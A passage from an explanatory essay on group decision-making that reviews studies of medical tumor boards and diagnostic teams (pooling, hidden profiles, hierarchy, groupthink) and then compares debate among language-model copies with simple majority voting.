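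That seems right for this team, but doctors can also disagree because they weigh the same facts differently. A surgeon and an oncologist may accept the same survival figures and still disagree about how much risk is worth taking for a chance of a cure. The result is partly reassuring, since these specialists evidently didn't give up their opinions just because the group had decided. But it also means a single recorded recommendation can hide a lot of remaining disagreement.

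### Seven teams diagnose the same patients

In 2015, seven teams from Denmark, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal and the UK each diagnosed the same 70 patients with interstitial lung disease from a London hospital. Each team had at least one clinician, one radiologist and one pathologist. The members first worked separately, listing up to five possible diagnoses for each patient with a probability for each diagnosis. They then met, reviewed all the data and produced a joint list in the same form.

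The usual measure of agreement in such studies is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means that two teams agree perfectly, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would produce. Suppose two teams each say that 20 of 100 patients have a disease. If each team picked its 20 patients at random, on average they would both say yes for 4% of patients and both say no for 64%, and so agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

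For the diagnosis that each team ranked first, kappa between the seven teams was 0.50, which researchers usually call moderate. For individual diseases, the researchers used a weighted kappa, which treats a small difference in probability as a smaller disagreement than a large one:

| Disease | Description | Weighted kappa between teams |
|---|---|---|
| Lung disease linked to connective tissue disease | Damage from an autoimmune illness such as scleroderma | 0.73 |
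| Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Progressive scarring with no known cause | 0.71 |
| Non-specific interstitial pneumonia | A more uniform pattern of inflammation or scarring | 0.42 |
| Hypersensitivity pneumonitis | A reaction to something inhaled, such as mould | 0.29 |

A patient with suspected hypersensitivity pneumonitis could easily get a different diagnosis from a different team, even though every team had an expert from each specialty. The researchers called for standard guidelines for diagnosing the disease.

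However, kappa measures agreement between teams, not the accuracy of their diagnoses. Teams that make the same mistake have a high kappa, and one team's correct diagnosis lowers kappa when the other six are wrong.

The researchers tested accuracy by looking at how long the patients lived. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is usually deadlier than the other diseases, so if a team diagnoses it correctly, the patients given that diagnosis should die sooner than the rest. The joint diagnosis separated the two groups better than the clinician's own diagnosis in five of the seven teams, and better than the radiologist's in four. Both results are weak evidence that the joint diagnosis was more accurate, since seven coin tosses produce five or more heads about 23% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

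The meetings had a clearer effect on confidence. When the teams diagnosed idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, they gave it a probability above 65% in 77% of cases, compared with 65% of cases for clinicians and 66% for radiologists working alone. The extra confidence would be justified if the joint diagnoses were more accurate, but the survival data only weakly support that.

Walsh, Maher and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of a clinical diagnosis of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, show how well individual doctors can do in the same field. In their study, 404 doctors each assessed all 60 cases without consulting other specialties. The researchers scored them with the C-index, roughly the chance that, of two patients, the one whose diagnosis implies the worse outlook dies first. Guessing would score 0.5. A panel of experts in the disease scored 0.74. Among doctors with more than 20 years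 of experience, those at universities scored 0.72, as did those at other hospitals who attended weekly team meetings.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that regular meetings raise experienced doctors outside universities to the level of experts. If so, discussion may help future patients by teaching the doctors, even when it does little for the current patient. But the researchers did not assign anyone to attend meetings, and doctors who go every week may be more interested in these diseases to begin with. The weekly attenders also scored worse than the experts, by a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

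Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to good arguments. Lung cancer boards at four Danish university hospitals disagreed about the stage or the aim of treatment in 16 of 60 invented cases. In October 2024, 52 specialists met in regional groups with their usual colleagues to reconsider 15 of the most disputed cases. The groups agreed on whether to attempt a cure in eight of the 15, compared with none before. But this time one radiologist and one nuclear medicine specialist presented the scans to everybody, so the groups no longer started from different readings. The organisers had also picked these cases because the boards had disagreed about them, and some of that disagreement would probably have disappeared on a second attempt anyway.

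*The Diagnostic Yield of the Multidisciplinary Discussion in Patients With COVID-19 Pneumonia*, a small study, has a better standard of correctness because it compares the diagnosis at each stage of consultation with the one the team reached once it had the autopsy data. A lung specialist alone was right in 74.1% of cases, a radiologist in 76.9%, and the two together in 80.8%. Adding a pathologist raised this to 96.2% (25 of 26 cases), but the pathologist alone was right in 25 of 27. Nearly all of the improvement could therefore have come from the pathologist's own opinion.

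### Combining opinions without a meeting

If the benefit comes from gathering several experts, a hospital could skip the meeting and combine their separate opinions by a fixed rule. Researchers call this pooling, and voting is the best-known rule. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) tested another rule on 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise diagnosis. The 2,069 users in the study worked alone and submitted ranked lists of possible diagnoses.

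The researchers gave each person's first diagnosis a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on, then added up the weights for each diagnosis. For example, three doctors consider a patient with chest pain. The first suspects a heart attack, the second an inflamed heart lining and the third pneumonia, but each puts a blood clot in the lung second. The clot gets 1.5 points and every other diagnosis gets 1, so the clot leads the combined list. Pooling can thus produce an answer that no member would have given alone, without any discussion.

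Barnett and colleagues found that individuals had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 62.5% of cases. Pooling two people's lists raised this by 12.5 percentage points, and pooling nine raised it to 85.6%. In the 166 cases that a specialist in the relevant field had worked on, such as a cardiologist with a heart case, the specialists were right 66.3% of the time. The pooled lists of two doctors from other fields were right 77.7% of the time, and those of nine were right 85.5% of the time.

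These gains are large, but the conditions were favourable. The people who wrote the teaching cases knew the answers and had already selected the relevant facts, while a doctor with a real patient has to find them. Having the right diagnosis among three also doesn't tell a doctor which one to treat. When the researchers counted only the first diagnosis on the combined list, groups of nine were right in 70.3% of cases. Even when each person contributed a single diagnosis and only the group's first choice counted, nine people still beat one by 19.7 percentage points. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* criticises the method on practical grounds, because people had to judge by hand whether differently worded diagnoses matched, which is slow and open to dispute.

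Pooling also works on real scans. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) found that combining radiologists' separate readings of mammograms detected more cancers than single radiologists did. Pooling also makes a patient's result depend less on which doctor is on duty. *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues) found that, in breast and skin cancer diagnosis, pooling five experts' decisions roughly halved the variation in sensitivity, the share of cancers that a reader catches.

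Pooled opinions can be less accurate than those of the group's best member. *Diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, summarises a 2016 study in which Kurvers and his co-workers used more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by over 140 doctors. They combined the diagnoses either by majority vote or by following the most confident doctor. The group could outperform its best member only when the members were about equally accurate.

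If three doctors make their mistakes independently and each is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the vote is right only 79% of the time. That is better than the average member but worse than the best one, because the two weaker doctors sometimes outvote the stronger one. Real doctors also share some mistakes, so voting is less useful in practice than in these examples. A hospital could follow its best diagnostician instead, but it would need records of past accuracy to know who that is.

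Voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters share. In *The Potential of Collective Intelligence in Emergency Medicine*, Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues (2017) simulated votes using the diagnoses that 285 medical students had each made for six simulated patients with shortness of breath. Choosing the most common diagnosis among five students raised accuracy by 22 percentage points over the average individual, and groups of 25 were almost always right. But in all six cases, the correct diagnosis was also the most popular one among the students as a whole. The researchers point out that in what they call "wicked cases", where a wrong answer is the most popular, accuracy falls towards zero as the group grows. Discussion could improve on voting in these cases if it allows someone with the right answer to change the others' minds.

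### Pairs who talk

Hautz, Kämmer and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of conversation directly in *Diagnostic Performance by Medical Students Working Individually or in Teams*. They randomly assigned 88 students in Berlin to work alone or in pairs. Each student or pair diagnosed six simulated patients with breathing problems, choosing tests from a list of 30 and then one of 20 diagnoses. Students working alone were right in 50.0% of cases, and pairs were right in 67.8%.

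This difference could arise simply because two people are more likely to include one who knows the answer. To test this, the researchers built simulated pairs from the students who had worked alone and took the more confident student's answer. These pairs were right in 56.7% of cases, so about 7 percentage points of the gain came from having a second person and about 11 from working together. The real pairs did not order more tests or have better background knowledge, so they apparently made better use of the same kind of information.

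This is the best evidence here that talking helps, but the effect may well be smaller than 11 points. Only 28 students worked alone, and they may have been weak for their level. In the 2017 simulation, which included a different group from the same school, 48 fourth-year students took the same test alone and scored 69.4%, slightly more than the talking pairs in the 2015 experiment. Their curriculum had included more clinical practice, so the two groups aren't fully comparable, but their score still suggests that the 50% baseline was low.

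A follow-up experiment by Kämmer, Ernst and colleagues (2023), *Collaboration during the diagnostic decision-making process*, found a smaller benefit. They assigned 109 students to work alone or in pairs and split diagnosis into two tasks. In one, the students interpreted test results such as X-rays and heart tracings. In the other, they received already-interpreted results and had to work out the diagnosis. Pairs scored 51% on the first task, compared with 44% for students working alone, and 49% on the second, compared with 43%. After adjustment for other differences, the pairs' advantage was about 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 9).

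The researchers then formed all 741 possible pairs from the students who had worked alone. If each pair had followed the member with the higher score on an earlier knowledge test, it would have reached 48% on interpreting results and 47% on diagnosis, about as good as the real pairs. If each pair had always adopted the better of its two answers, it would have reached 59% and 64%. So the real pairs seem to have missed many correct answers that one of their members could have supplied. Psychologists say "truth wins" when one member with the right answer is enough to convince the rest of the group, which often didn't happen here.

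Hautz, Hautz and Kämmer (2020) report in *Whether two heads are better than one is the wrong question* that three students working alone would be more accurate than a pair who talked, if the three followed their most confident member. In the 2015 experiment, a student working alone took 2 minutes 25 seconds per case, and a pair took 4 minutes 27 seconds. Three separate opinions on this task therefore took about seven minutes of working time, and one conversation between two students took about nine. Hautz, Hautz and Kämmer still defend collaboration, partly because hospital doctors have to work in teams anyway, and they argue that researchers should ask when to talk and when to work alone.

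Like the lung disease teams, the talking pairs were more confident than people working alone, averaging 7.0 on a ten-point scale against 5.9, but their confidence was no better a guide to whether they were right. The difference between the two partners' confidence ratings was more informative, averaging 1.8 points when the pair's diagnosis was wrong and 1.2 when it was right. To use this difference as a warning, a hospital would need to record both partners' ratings as well as their joint answer.

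### Exchanging numbers without arguments

People can influence each other without a conversation. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, tested this with 2,941 clinicians on a phone app. The clinicians read a short case, estimated the patient's risk of a bad outcome from 0 to 100% and chose a treatment. They then had two chances to revise their answers. In the network groups of 40, each clinician saw the average risk estimate of four others before revising, but no names, arguments or treatment choices. In the control groups, clinicians revised alone.

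Accuracy rose from 76.3 to 81.3% in the networks and from 76.8 to 79.3% among the controls, so about half of the networks' improvement came from looking at the case again. Any study that compares opinions before and after a meeting has this problem, because some of the change would have happened without the meeting. In the seven-team study, for example, members always made the joint diagnosis on their second look at the case.

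The clinicians with the worst first estimates improved most. Accuracy in the least accurate quarter rose from 46.1 to 62.9% in the networks and from 47.2 to 55.9% among the controls, who worked alone. Part of this is regression to the mean, since people who are far off on one attempt tend to come closer on the next. The most accurate quarter fell by about 3 points with or without a network, probably for the same reason. But regression doesn't explain why the least accurate quarter gained about 8 points more in the networks than alone. Centola and colleagues found that accurate clinicians revised their estimates less than inaccurate ones, so the averages people saw moved gradually towards the better estimates.

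The benefit for treatment is less clear. The share of clinicians who chose the correct treatment rose by 7.3 percentage points in the networks and 4.3 among the controls. But the networks started lower, and both groups ended at about 51% correct when the results are averaged across the four quarters. The experiment shows that seeing other people's estimates helps individual clinicians more than reflecting alone. It didn't test pooling, and a hospital might do just as well by averaging everyone's first estimates.

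Still, these clinicians improved their risk estimates without hearing any arguments. Some of the apparent benefit of discussion at a tumor board may come from members learning roughly what the others think. Unlike in a hospital meeting, everyone in the network also had the same number of contacts and could not see each other's rank.

### When talking is worth the time

Discussion should help most when one member has a fact or an argument that the others will recognise as decisive. In the prostate cancer case, the members could have chosen more radiation if they had voted before anyone mentioned the earlier radiation dose. But the member who has the fact must mention it, and groups often fail to bring out information that only one person has.

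A group is less likely to settle on the right answer when that answer is hard to demonstrate. A student who reads a blurry X-ray correctly may be unable to prove it to a partner who reads it differently, and the partner may be more persuasive. This could explain why the pairs in the 2023 experiment fell so far short of the better of their members' separate answers. When the members are about equally good, have the same complete file and must pick from a list of diagnoses, the evidence favours collecting more separate opinions over more discussion.

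Treatment plans are harder to pool than diagnoses. One doctor may want surgery followed by chemotherapy, another chemotherapy first, and a third a further scan before deciding. A vote can pick one of these plans, but it can't show that the scan would settle the disagreement between the first two doctors. Most pooling experiments concern diagnosis or yes-or-no decisions about scans, so they understate what a good meeting might contribute to planning. Kee and colleagues studied real treatment decisions and found no clear gain from discussion, but their measure would have missed some of its most useful contributions.

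The order of individual judgment and discussion also matters. Hautz, Hautz and Kämmer recommend combining individual and group phases. If members write down their opinions first, the board can still pool them, see where members disagree, and spend its time on the disputed cases. A board that talks first cannot recover the separate opinions later, because everyone has already heard everyone else.

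## How do hierarchy, groupthink and missing information spoil a board's decision?

A board can discuss only what its members say aloud. If the radiation oncologist in the prostate cancer case had kept quiet about the earlier dose, the others might never have noticed the omission. A nurse may be afraid to correct a surgeon, and a doctor may not mention a letter because they assume everyone has read it. A team that enjoys working together may stop looking for flaws in its plans, and by the fortieth patient, members may keep quiet because they want to go home.

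### Scoring a meeting

Much of the evidence from real boards comes from trained observers who fill in a form called MDT-MODe, the Metric for the Observation of Decision-Making. For each patient, the observer rates the information the team received and each member's contribution from 1 to 5. Information from scans gets a 5 if the team saw the images, a 3 if someone relayed a report, and a 1 if the team got nothing. Information about the patient's wishes gets a 5 for thorough first-hand knowledge and a 3 for good second-hand knowledge. A member gets a 5 for a clear contribution from their own specialty and a 1 for silence. The observer also notes whether the team reached a decision, postponed it or left it unclear.

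These marks measure how a team reaches its decision, not whether the decision is correct. A radiologist who presents the images fluently but misreads them still earns full marks, and a team that chooses the right standard treatment in 20 seconds earns low ones. It is also unclear how well a high score predicts a good decision. Walraven, van der Hel and colleagues (2022) reviewed 74 studies in *Factors influencing the quality and functioning of oncological multidisciplinary team meetings* and noted that no evidence-based criteria guarantee a well-functioning meeting. The scores are still useful for showing what a team heard and who said it.

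### Whose knowledge counts

*The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings* (Soukup, Petrides and colleagues, 2016) analysed scores for 1,045 case reviews by four London cancer teams. Four surgeons from outside the teams scored the meetings live between 2010 and 2014. When two of them scored the same cases, their scores mostly agreed well.

On average, the teams received fairly good information about scans (3.80) and the patient's history (3.73). They heard much less about other illnesses (2.24), social and psychological circumstances (2.05) and the patient's own views on treatment (1.71). Surgeons' contributions averaged 3.54 and nurses' 2.21. The teams differed a good deal, however:

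| Average score, 1 to 5 | Breast | Colorectal | Lung | Urology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 4.67 | 4.04 | 4.69 | 2.59 |
| Other illnesses | 2.60 | 3.06 | 2.28 | 1.59 |
| Patient's views | 2.47 | 2.45 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Surgeon's contribution | 4.23 | 3.81 | 1.63 | 4.27 |
| Nurse's contribution | 3.23 | 3.48 | 1.95 | 1.18 |

If observers gave only whole marks, an average of 1.21 means that in roughly four out of five lung cases, or more, nobody said anything about what the patient wanted. The low scores also suggest that doctors seldom learned the patient's wishes from nurses beforehand and passed them on at the meeting, since good second-hand knowledge earns a 3 on the form.

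The two teams whose nurses contributed most also knew most about their patients' wishes. This is consistent with nurses bringing that knowledge, but four teams are too few to establish it. The observers were surgeons, so they may have recognised a surgeon's point more readily than a nurse's.

Other studies find that nurses say little. Carl He's *Multidisciplinary Team Meetings*, a review of barriers to these meetings, cites an observational study in which specialist nurses contributed to 58 of nearly 1,500 case discussions, or about 4%. In a British survey of lung cancer nurses, 51.7% said they were willing to challenge other members, and 19.1% found the meetings uncomfortable or intimidating. If about half of nurses would challenge a colleague, fear alone probably doesn't explain why they speak so rarely. Nurses in focus groups gave other reasons: they were unsure of their role, they felt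 undervalued, and hospitals scheduled the meetings around the doctors' availability.

Safety researchers call a difference in rank that hinders communication an authority gradient. The term comes from aviation, where researchers noticed the problem between pilots and co-pilots. Soukup and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in cancer meetings, and quote a doctor from an earlier interview study as saying, "I am always amazed how very able staff can be so passive". Their scores don't measure the gradient directly, because a nurse who is afraid to speak gets the same score of 1 as a nurse with nothing to add.

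Surgeons chaired all four teams, and contributing to the discussion seems to have interfered with chairing it. The more surgeons contributed to a case, the lower the score for chairing, though the correlation was weak (−0.19). The researchers explain this by saying that nobody can do two demanding tasks at once. As chair, a surgeon who favours an operation can also decide who speaks next and when the discussion ends, but we can't tell from these scores whether any chair used that power unfairly.

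### Facts that only one person has

Even members who are not afraid to speak can leave out an important fact. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, tasks in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling facts that individual members hold alone.

Suppose a surgeon, a lung specialist and an oncologist must choose between surgery and radiotherapy for a 79-year-old man with lung cancer. All three know that the tumor is small and easy to reach, and both facts favour surgery. Each doctor also knows something that the others don't. The surgeon has read that an earlier operation left the patient on a ventilator for a week. The lung specialist has seen his breathing get worse since the referral. The patient has told the oncologist that he dreads another operation. If every fact counts equally, each doctor sees two reasons for surgery and one against, so each prefers surgery, even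 though together they know three reasons against it.

A vote would be unanimous for the worse treatment. The pooling methods that did so well on diagnosis would therefore fail here, because in those experiments everyone had the same case file. Conversation could bring the three facts together, but simple probability makes this less likely than one might hope. If *n* members know a fact and each independently mentions it with probability *p*, it comes up in the discussion with probability

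1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When *p* is 50%, a fact that all three doctors know comes up 87.5% of the time, and a fact that only one doctor knows comes up 50% of the time. All three facts against surgery come up in only one discussion in eight. Adding members who know only the shared facts makes those facts almost certain to come up, but it doesn't raise the 50% chance for a fact that only one person knows.

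A group may still decide badly after its members share all the facts. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) studied what happens when people form an opinion from partial information and then learn the rest. In one experiment, 90 students read some of the facts about three candidates for a professorship and picked a favourite. They then read a record of an invented discussion that contained all the facts, and chose again. People tend to look harder for flaws in facts that contradict their first choice, so they stick with it too often. The researchers compared their results with those of real groups and estimated that almost half of groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if members exchanged every relevant fact.

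In the example, the oncologist might hear about the ventilator and reply that anaesthesia has improved since then. Having members write down their opinions before the meeting preserves disagreement, but a doctor who has already committed to surgery in writing may be slower to accept a reason against it.

Groups often choose badly even when their members' interests don't conflict. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that gave members the same preferences and paid them for choosing well, and groups still chose the inferior option most of the time. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the relevant information was split among members (a "hidden profile") than when everyone had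 all of it.

Three experiments tested the problem with medical teams. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing groups*, asked teams of three to diagnose two invented cases. They gave every member some of the information about each case and divided the rest among the members. The teams were more likely to discuss the shared information and brought it up earlier. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) ran a similar experiment, reported in a paper also called *Diagnosing groups*. Teams made more accurate diagnoses when they mentioned more of the unshared information, but mentioning more of the shared information didn't help.

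Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, used more realistic cases. They formed 24 teams, each with a resident (a doctor in specialist training), an intern (a newly qualified doctor) and a third-year medical student. Each member watched a different version of a filmed interview with an actor playing a patient. In half the cases, a clue crucial to the diagnosis appeared in only one version. The teams misdiagnosed those cases significantly more often than the others.

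These results show that medical training doesn't protect a team from the problem, but they may exaggerate its size on a real board. Radcliffe, Lyson and colleagues' *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making* (2019) lists trainees and students as the participants in all three experiments. Christensen's teams had also never worked together, whereas members of an established board know that the pathologist has seen the tissue, and they can ask about it.

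A less obvious question is who last spoke to the patient. *Zoom and its Discontents*, a paper on group decisions in children's heart care, gives the patient's current wellbeing as an example of a fact that only one member may know. On a cancer board that member is often a nurse, so the person with the least authority to speak up may be the one who knows the fact that is least likely to come up by chance.

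Seniority can also help. In the experiments by Larson and colleagues, team leaders repeated more of the case information than other members did, and they repeated unshared facts more and more as the discussion went on. A fact that one member mentions once is easy to forget, and a leader who repeats it helps the group remember it. In the 1998 experiment, leaders also asked more questions than anyone else. A group with nobody in charge might therefore use its information even less well than a group with a good chair.

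### Plans that fall through

A board that knows little about a patient's fitness and wishes may recommend a treatment that the patient can't tolerate or doesn't want. *Successful strategies in implementing a multidisciplinary team working* (2018) summarises a systematic review of 37 studies published between 2000 and 2008. Boards failed to reach a decision in 27 to 52% of cases, and 1 to 16% of the decisions they did reach could not be carried out. Recommendations are more likely to be carried out when the board has considered the patient's preferences, general fitness and other illnesses.

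Because of the hidden profile, the board would recommend surgery for the 79-year-old man, he would refuse, and the doctors would have to plan again while the tumor grew. If the oncologist had mentioned that the patient dreaded another operation, the board could at least have prepared a second option.

However, the share of abandoned plans is a poor measure of how often boards go wrong. Some patients deteriorate after the meeting, which no discussion could have predicted. Others turn down a treatment that the board was right to offer, as they should be free to do. The figure also leaves out bad recommendations that doctors carry out. For example, a frail patient may agree to an unsuitable operation because a board of specialists recommended it.

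He's review cites a study of 3,681 patients with early breast cancer that compared survival between those whose treatment followed the board's recommendation and those whose treatment did not. Estimated three-year survival was 98.98% in the first group and 97.19% in the second. But doctors may depart from a plan because a patient is frail, and frailty also shortens life, so the patients in the second group might have done no better by following the recommendation. Survival studies of boards in general have the same selection problem.

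### The end of the list

A member of one British team told researchers that the meeting sometimes covered up to 70 patients after a full day of clinics, and asked, "Would you want to be number 70?" Lamb, Sevdalis and colleagues (2013), in *Multidisciplinary Cancer Team Meeting Structure and Treatment Decisions*, examined whether decision-making worsened during meetings, using 298 cases that a London urology team discussed at seven meetings. The team reached a decision in 254 of them (85%). Later cases were less likely to get a decision, and had poorer information and weaker teamwork, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.37. Squaring these correlations shows that a case's position in the meeting was associated with between 2 and 14% of the variation in these measures.

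Long meetings looked good in some respects, as information and teamwork were better when there were more cases and more members present (correlations of 0.29 to 0.43). But all patients discussed at the same meeting share the same number of cases, so that comparison has only seven independent data points, even though the study covers 298 patients. A lower rate of decisions isn't always a failure, since postponing a case may be the best choice if the pathology report hasn't arrived.

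Soukup, Lamb and colleagues (2020), in *A multicentre cross‐sectional observational study of cancer multidisciplinary teams*, had more data and a better scoring method. They filmed 30 meetings of three English teams, for breast, colorectal and gynaecological cancer, which discussed 822 cases. The gynaecological team averaged 43 cases per meeting, in just under three hours. To help the teams forget the camera, the researchers used a small one with its recording light off and discarded each team's first two meetings. They scored the discussions with a version of the same form and also counted questions, answers and friendly or hostile reactions.

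| Average per case | First half of meeting | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of information (6 to 30) | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| Quality of members' contributions (total score) | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Questions asked | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Negative reactions | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Clinical complexity of the case | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Minutes left per remaining patient | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Members may have contributed less in the second half for reasons other than fatigue. The cases were simpler, so the members may have had less to say about them. They also had less time for each patient, and attendance fell as the second half went on.

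Soukup and colleagues therefore adjusted for complexity, time pressure, attendance and the amount of interaction. The contribution score still fell by 0.07 points with each further decision, or 1.4 points over 20 patients, but the quality of the information was no longer linked to how many decisions the team had already made. This makes sense if somebody prepares the patient's history and scans beforehand, while the discussion depends on people who have been sitting in the room for two hours. Teams asked fewer questions in the second half of the meeting, although asking questions was more strongly linked to good contributions then than in the first half.

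Fatigue is a plausible cause of the remaining decline, and He cites another study, of meetings that averaged 18 cases, in which the quality of case presentations consistently fell after the tenth. But chairs may put the cases that most need discussion first, and a complexity score won't capture everything they know about a case. A hospital could settle the question with little effort by discussing its cases in random order. That would show whether patients discussed late get a worse discussion, but somebody would have to judge the recommendations to find out whether they also get worse treatment.

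### Groupthink and other kinds of agreement

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis examined why President Kennedy's capable advisers supported the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, and compared this with other American failures, such as the lack of preparation for the attack on Pearl Harbor. He concluded that members of a close-knit group can come to value unity above a realistic look at their options. He called this groupthink, a word people often use more loosely when a team agrees on a bad plan. The danger is greatest when the group has little contact with outsiders, works under stress and has a leader who makes his own preference clear. Members then suppress their doubts, take each other's silence for consent and explain away warnings. They put pressure on anyone who dissents, and some act as "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information.

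A tumor board seems to fit some of this description. The same people meet every week, often under time pressure, and a senior surgeon may open with a preferred plan. But most of Janis's evidence came from looking back at decisions he already knew had failed. Suppose a historian finds signs of groupthink in 15 of 20 committees that made disastrous decisions. If 60 of 80 committees that avoided disaster showed the same signs, the rate would be 75% in both groups, and the signs would not predict failure. Janis also looked at two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, but he knew how those had ended too. In 1993 the management researchers Ramon Aldag and Sally Riggs Fuller criticised the theory for relying on retrospective accounts of fiascos. Laboratory experiments have since given it mixed support. Leaders who push their own view tend to narrow the discussion, but close-knit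 groups, which are central to the theory, have not consistently made worse decisions.

The evidence from health care is even thinner. *Successful strategies in implementing a multidisciplinary team working* warns that teams risk groupthink when members keep their disagreement to themselves, and says researchers still need to find out how often members dissent. It cites an Australian survey in which 85% of doctors had disagreed with treatment recommendations and 71% had not voiced their dissent, and concludes that this silence promoted groupthink.

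The survey is good evidence that boards can look more united than they are. But keeping quiet is only one of Janis's symptoms of groupthink, and people also do it for other reasons. Time pressure and a sense of hierarchy are He's explanation for unspoken disagreement. A junior doctor who thinks the surgeon is wrong but is afraid to say so is deferring to rank. This can happen on a team whose members barely know or even dislike each other, whereas groupthink in Janis's sense depends on members wanting to preserve the group's unity. Both produce false consensus, but a less intimidating chair would help the junior doctor speak up and might not reduce groupthink in a team of old friends.

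Other kinds of agreement are reasonable. An oncologist may accept the surgeon's opinion on whether a tumor is operable because the surgeon knows more about it. When the guidelines clearly favour one treatment, competent doctors who check the case separately should all choose it. In a study of colorectal boards that He cites, discussion changed the management of 50% of complex cases and only 3.4% of routine ones. We can therefore infer very little about how well a team works from a lack of dissent over a routine case.

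The teams in the filmed meetings did not seem to avoid all friction. Soukup and colleagues counted an average of two to three negative reactions per patient, a category that includes disagreement but also tension, antagonism and whispering to a neighbour. The breast cancer team had 3.9 per patient and the gynaecological team 1.4. The gynaecological team may have been more deferential, or it may just have been more polite or had easier cases.

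Members' private opinions are more informative than their behaviour in the meeting, because they show whether those who went along with a decision agreed with it. On the lung cancer team that Kee and colleagues studied, specialists who had initially preferred a different treatment usually still disagreed with the group's choice afterwards, so they had not persuaded themselves to agree for the sake of the team. This does not show whether their colleagues knew they still disagreed.

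## Does debate between models beat a simple vote?

Debate among copies of a model usually beats a single answer from that model. It beats a vote among separate answers much less often, at least when both methods use the same amount of compute. The main exceptions are when the models start from different evidence or when most of them start out wrong.

### How a debate works

Most of this research builds on a procedure that Du and colleagues published in 2023. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, set it out like this:

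1. Several models receive the same question, and each writes an answer with its reasons, without access to the others' replies.
2. Each model receives the question again, together with its own previous response and everyone else's. The prompt asks it to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer.
3. The models repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, reading the latest responses each time.
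4. A program counts the final answers, and the most common one wins.

Du and colleagues reported that debate beat a single model on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. But steps 1 and 4 on their own are a vote, so a comparison with one model can't show whether the improvement came from collecting several answers or from the models reading each other's answers in between.

A fair comparison also has to give the debate and the vote the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Three models debating for three rounds make nine calls, but they use more tokens than nine separate answers would because they also read one another's answers. Suppose the question and each answer are 200 tokens long. A separate answer then uses 400 tokens. The debate uses 3,600 tokens for its nine calls, plus 2,400 for reading other models' answers in the last two rounds.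 Those 6,000 tokens are enough for 15 separate answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives the general formula. A debate among *K* models over *T* rounds uses as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one call (½ in the example). The cost of reading grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Companies usually charge less for tokens that a model reads than for tokens it writes, so a vote at the same price would have somewhere between 9 and 15 answers.

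Comparing a debate with a vote can be informative even when the two don't use equal amounts of computation. If a vote that uses less computation does as well as the debate, the debate wasn't worth the extra computation, but if the debate does better, the vote might have caught up with more answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this reasoning to nine published studies of debate and similar systems. The multi-model system had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the system was compared with several answers sampled from one model.

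### Why voting might do most of the work

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two ingredients by counting the answers of five models before any debate and again afterwards. They used two small models, each debating copies of itself, on seven sets of questions:

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
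| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote among the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote scored higher than the debate on average and took less computation. Most of the gap for Qwen comes from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six sets, Qwen's vote and debate were practically tied, at 73.2% and 73.4%, while Llama's vote stayed ahead, at 69.7% to 67.2%. So debate added little to a vote in this experiment, but the average overstates how much harm it did.

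Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model of belief. Imagine that each language model has an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. It answers by drawing a ball at random, and whenever it reads an answer, it adds a ball of that colour. If *a* of its *A* balls are for the right answer, its chance of being right is *p* = *a*/*A*. After it reads *n* answers, *c* of them right, the chance becomes

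(*a* + *c*) / (*A* + *n*)

If the models it reads are also right with probability *p*, then *c* averages *np*, and the new chance averages (*Ap* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*), which equals *p*. This kind of process is called a martingale. Its value can move up or down, but the expected next value is always the current one.

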